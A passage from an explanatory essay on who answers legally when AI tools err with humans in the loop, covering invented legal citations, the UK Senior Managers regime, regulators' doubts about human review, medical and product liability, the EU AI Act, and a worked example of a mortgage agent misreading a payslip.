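| A senior manager | Ask for tests, error figures and enough staff | She may collect proof of her diligence without fixing anything |
| The organisation | Prevent harm when that costs less than paying for it | It may treat compensation as a running cost |
| The supplier | Fix a flaw once for all its customers | It may not know how customers use the product, and may limit its liability by contract |

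### Lawyers and invented cases

The legal profession mainly holds the signer responsible. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her legal arguments have a proper basis.

The best-known case about AI-invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's suit against an airline. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, did the research with ChatGPT, which made up several court decisions. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had not read the cases, signed the filing. When the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, both men at first stood by the filing. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars jointly. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool,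 but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

Relying on somebody else's research does not excuse a lawyer in England either. In a 2025 case against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities that the claimant's side cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator. It also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such filings, so the person who signs is not solely responsible for preventing them.

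The signature works well as an attribution rule because the lawyer's duty is clear and she can fulfil it. She needs only a few minutes to check whether a case exists, and she can delete anything she can't confirm. If she doesn't check, the other side can and has a strong motive to, and the court knows who signed the filing.

A loan officer's signature has fewer of these advantages. Whether an applicant can afford a mortgage is partly a judgment, the officer may lack the power to change the decision, and no opposing party checks her refusal letters for mistakes. Even among lawyers, the rule has done more to identify who is responsible than to prevent errors. Courts have dealt with many hundreds of filings containing invented citations since *Mata*.

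### The Senior Managers regime and "reasonable steps"

Britain's Senior Managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016, makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a financial firm. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the regulator can penalise her only if it shows that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent or stop the breach.

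If the fictional bank's head of lending holds such a post, she doesn't automatically answer for each of the agent's 20 daily errors. She may have taken reasonable steps if she had the agent tested, hired enough officers and acted on the error figures, even though some wrong letters went out. She would find it much harder to defend herself if she never asked how often the agent wrongly refuses people.

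A case from before the current wave of AI shows how the test applies to bought-in technology. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its main supplier properly, including by reassessing whether the supplier could do the job. An executive who accepts an AI supplier's assurances without testing them could face a similar charge.

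The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also draws on past cases about computer systems. It concludes that boards, and senior managers within their own areas, must carefully consider what they will use a new AI tool for. It's less clear how well a senior manager must understand the tool. Another law firm, HCR Law, asks whether a general grasp of the tool's purpose and features is enough, or whether she must also understand its more complex workings.

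What the bank's decision-maker needs to know about the agent would reasonably depend on the decision she has to make. She needs to know that the agent misreads payslips, how often the bank's officers catch this, and whether self-employed applicants fare worse than others, but not how a language model calculates its next word.

### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

Neither the head of lending nor her officers can examine all 100,000 decisions that the agent prepares in a year. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, questioned whether human-in-the-loop control was adequate. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that they thought overseeing individual outputs was not enough, and that it was more important for somebody to be accountable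 for the whole process.

Scale and speed are a large part of what makes human oversight difficult. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an advisory group warned that keeping a human in the loop could become harder as firms adopt agents and move them from back offices to market-facing work. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's advice on oversight.

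That advice appeared on 10 June in the FSB's consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Its 12 proposed practices include board oversight, clear accountability, risk assessment, performance management and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB's non-binding recommendations therefore still include human oversight, but as one control among several.

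Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, had been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversee processes that AI increasingly handles.

Britain has kept its existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority launched the Mills Review in January 2026 to consider AI in retail finance. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the review made seven recommendations, but the Senior Managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for customers, will not change. The law firm Slaughter and May quotes the review's finding that the "overall regulatory framework remains sound" and says there will be no separate AI rulebook.

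Firms had struggled to work out how the old rules applied, and a parliamentary committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), it covers customers' interests, governance and accountability, and firms' ability to keep operating when systems fail. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that more than 200 companies had failings and that lawyers expect enforcement.

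On 24 November, the FCA also published its expectations for AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for the firm's obligations when it uses AI agents. Executives therefore know whom the FCA will approach, but they still have to guess how much testing or sampling would satisfy it. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October findings give little indication of what the regulator expects.

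American banks have even less guidance on agents. Guda and colleagues report that the main federal guidance on managing the risks of banks' models, revised in April 2026, expressly excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. Banks have to rely on their general risk management instead. Lenders must still give accurate reasons for refusing credit, even though in 2025 the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on how that duty applies to AI.

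### Doctors, hospitals and device makers

A doctor is negligent if she falls below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in her field would have done. In England, she generally meets that standard if a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did and their view is logically defensible. An AI's advice is part of the evidence about what she should have done, but it doesn't replace the standard.

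Suppose a patient comes to harm after a doctor chooses between a standard and an unusual dose of a drug:

| AI's advice | Doctor's choice | Her likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | Strong |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | Weak, unless she had a good reason that applied to this patient |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | Fairly strong, even if the AI turns out to have been right |
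| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | Weak, unless she can justify the dose without relying only on the AI |

Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, pointed out with Gerke and Cohen in 2019 that these rules encourage doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do. That protects patients from strange advice but loses much of the benefit when the AI's advice is better than the doctor's own judgment. The standard can also change. If most competent doctors come to rely on a tool that catches cancers they would miss, a doctor who ignores it will be harder to defend. The mock jurors in the chemotherapy study already gave doctors some credit for following AI advice.

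The hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it can also be negligent itself. Suppose it adjusts a scan-reading system to raise fewer alarms without telling the radiologists, and the system misses a bleed. A radiologist who also misses the bleed may be at fault, but so may the hospital, because it chose the setting. Making the hospital pay damages gives it a reason to test the setting, which no radiologist could do from her own cases.

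A manufacturer may be liable for a defective product or for failing to warn of its dangers. In many American states, it can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who is then expected to use her judgment for the patient. A human reviewer can therefore reduce the manufacturer's liability, which gives the manufacturer a reason to describe its product as advice. Federal law also blocks many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding approval process, but most AI devices have gone through a less demanding process.

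### Suppliers in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides duties between a "provider", which develops an AI system or has one developed and sells it under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses the system in its work. The software firm that supplies the fictional bank's agent is the provider, and the bank is the deployer.

For a high-risk system, such as the bank's lending agent, the provider must manage risks, document the system, write instructions and design it so that people can oversee it. The bank must follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, check the quality of data it controls, monitor the system and keep logs. These duties apply from December 2027. If the bank puts its own name on the agent or modifies it substantially, it can also take on the provider's duties.

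Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that most of the bank's duties concern how it manages the system. The bank guarantees that it has monitoring in place, but doesn't guarantee that the system will cause no harm. It has a stricter duty to suspend the system once it has reason to think the system may pose certain risks. The company that trained the underlying language model also has general duties. It must document known weaknesses, but it probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

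The AI Act relies mainly on supervision and fines. Compensation comes from other laws, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused her harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once she has shown that it is likely.

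Under this directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective system even if a human approved its output. If a doctor carelessly accepts the output of a defective diagnostic system, the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to fix the system rather than count on doctors to catch its errors, although it may be able to recover part of what it pays from the doctor or hospital afterwards.

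But the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data files, not purely financial loss. A patient whose cancer was missed could therefore use it, but not a loan applicant who lost her deposit on a house.

### When does a firm answer for an AI's unexpected act?

So far, a person has usually approved the harmful decision. Reed and colleagues ask what happens when an AI agent acts alone and does something the firm neither wanted nor expected. If the AI only makes recommendations, they see no change in who is responsible. The firm has to use training and procedures to prevent rubber-stamping.

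With an agent, the firm sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Like Matthias, Reed and colleagues argue that this weakens people's ability to foresee and control what happens, which regulation normally takes for granted. They think the comparison with employees only goes so far, because an agent is less predictable. On their analysis, whether the firm must answer depends largely on what kind of duty it has:

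| Kind of duty | Example | Does the firm answer for an act nobody expected? |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve an outcome | Data protection principles and the FCA's principles for firms | In theory yes, whatever the cause |
| Take care | British and EU rules on harmful content on online platforms | Only if it failed to identify and limit foreseeable risks |
| Follow a process | Much of the EU AI Act | Only if it skipped a required step |

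The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that it was dealing with a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

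Reed and colleagues argue that outcome duties are less strict in practice than they look. Regulators publish guidance and tend to be more lenient with firms that follow it. They also require firms to have controls, and because controls can reduce risk but not eliminate it, a severe penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. The result is a standard of "due diligence", which is higher than reasonable care but less than a guarantee.

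Even due diligence may be too demanding a standard for a firm that lacks the necessary information. A supplier may know of a weakness and keep it confidential, or may not know of it at all. The weakness may also appear only when one company's model is combined with another company's software. The firm is then responsible for a risk it could not understand or control.

Reed and colleagues would keep the firm mainly responsible but extend oversight to its suppliers. One way is through contracts, since FCA outsourcing rules already require firms to make sure that suppliers disclose problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data. Another is to use a British power to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system as "critical third parties" and supervise them directly. Reed and colleagues also want monitoring while agents are running, which would itself require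 AI, and a provisional standard that an agent must perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation.

They admit that suppliers will resist making promises about unpredictable behaviour, that foreign governments may object to British supervision of their companies, and that regulators may lack the expertise. They suggest that regulators might instead have major AI providers analyse the risks to the whole system. That would hand an important part of supervision to companies with a large stake in the result. Microsoft, itself a major AI supplier, funded the research, though the paper's main proposal would increase suppliers' duties.

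A more basic objection, in line with Königs's argument, is that a risk can be foreseeable even if the particular act is unexpected. The fictional bank chose an agent that it knew would get about 5,000 cases a year wrong. It keeps the savings, and it could have given the agent less freedom. If ignorance of the details reduced its responsibility, the bank would gain by buying an agent it didn't understand.

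This objection seems right about compensation. The customer dealt with the bank, and the bank is better placed than she is to recover the money from a supplier. The objection is weaker as a reason to punish the bank or its executives for a flaw that a supplier concealed. Reed and colleagues can accept this distinction, since they don't want to reduce the firm's responsibility and they argue that the firm must technically restrict what an agent can do.

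They also point out that a firm that monitors its agent closely creates evidence of its own failures, and that one finding of bias could count against it under financial, data protection and AI rules at once. Firms may therefore prefer not to monitor closely. A "reasonable steps" test can counter this if the regulator treats failing to monitor as a failure to take reasonable steps.

The human standard also needs more detail. Suppose officers working alone would get 40 of 400 daily files wrong and the agent gets 20 wrong. The agent does better overall, but if all 20 errors affect customers of one payroll company, whose payslips any competent officer could read, it does much worse than the officers would for those customers. A regulator would have to decide whether to compare averages, groups of customers or individual cases.

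### One refused mortgage, five possible answers

Suppose the bank uses the same agent to lend in London and Frankfurt, so both British and EU rules affect it. In 2028, the agent again reads an income of 2,400 euros as 1,400 and recommends refusing a London applicant's mortgage. The officer approves without opening the payslip, and the applicant loses a 9,000-euro deposit on a house.

The officer answers mainly to her employer. The FCA's basic conduct rules also require her to work with due skill, care and diligence, but the FCA is unlikely to penalise her for one missed payslip. Unlike a lawyer who submits an invented citation, she had 100 files that day and a screen that showed the wrong figure first. The bank can fairly criticise her for not opening the document, but it also has to examine how it set up her job.

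The officer's manager knew that the team had changed only two of the agent's 2,000 recommendations that week, when about 100 were probably wrong. She had good reason to suspect that nobody was reviewing them properly, but she told no one. The same conduct rules apply to her, and her failure affected many more applicants than the officer's did.

The head of lending is the responsible executive under the Senior Managers regime. To penalise her, the FCA would first have to show that the bank broke a rule. A single wrong refusal might not be enough to show that, but a year of them would be stronger evidence. If her monthly reports covered unpaid loans but never wrong refusals, and she didn't ask for the missing figures, she probably didn't take reasonable steps. If she asked for them and the manager hid the result, she has a much better defence.

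The bank answers to the applicant. It should correct its records and reconsider her application. She can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation, or bring a claim if the bank broke data protection law in handling her income data. Neither route guarantees her 9,000 euros, because a bank has no general duty to lend and she would have to show that a correct reading would have got her the mortgage. A refusal letter that gave the agent's income figure would at least show her the mistake.

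The supplier had known since January that its agent misread this payslip layout, but it didn't warn the bank. The applicant can't claim her financial loss under the Product Liability Directive, and she has no contract with the supplier. If the bank's contract with the supplier requires prompt notice of known faults, the bank can claim its losses, up to any cap in the contract. If the fault led to 200 wrong refusals that each cost the bank 9,000 euros, the bank would lose 1.8 million euros. With a cap of 50,000 euros, it would recover less than 3% of that, and the supplier would have little financial reason to warn it sooner next time.
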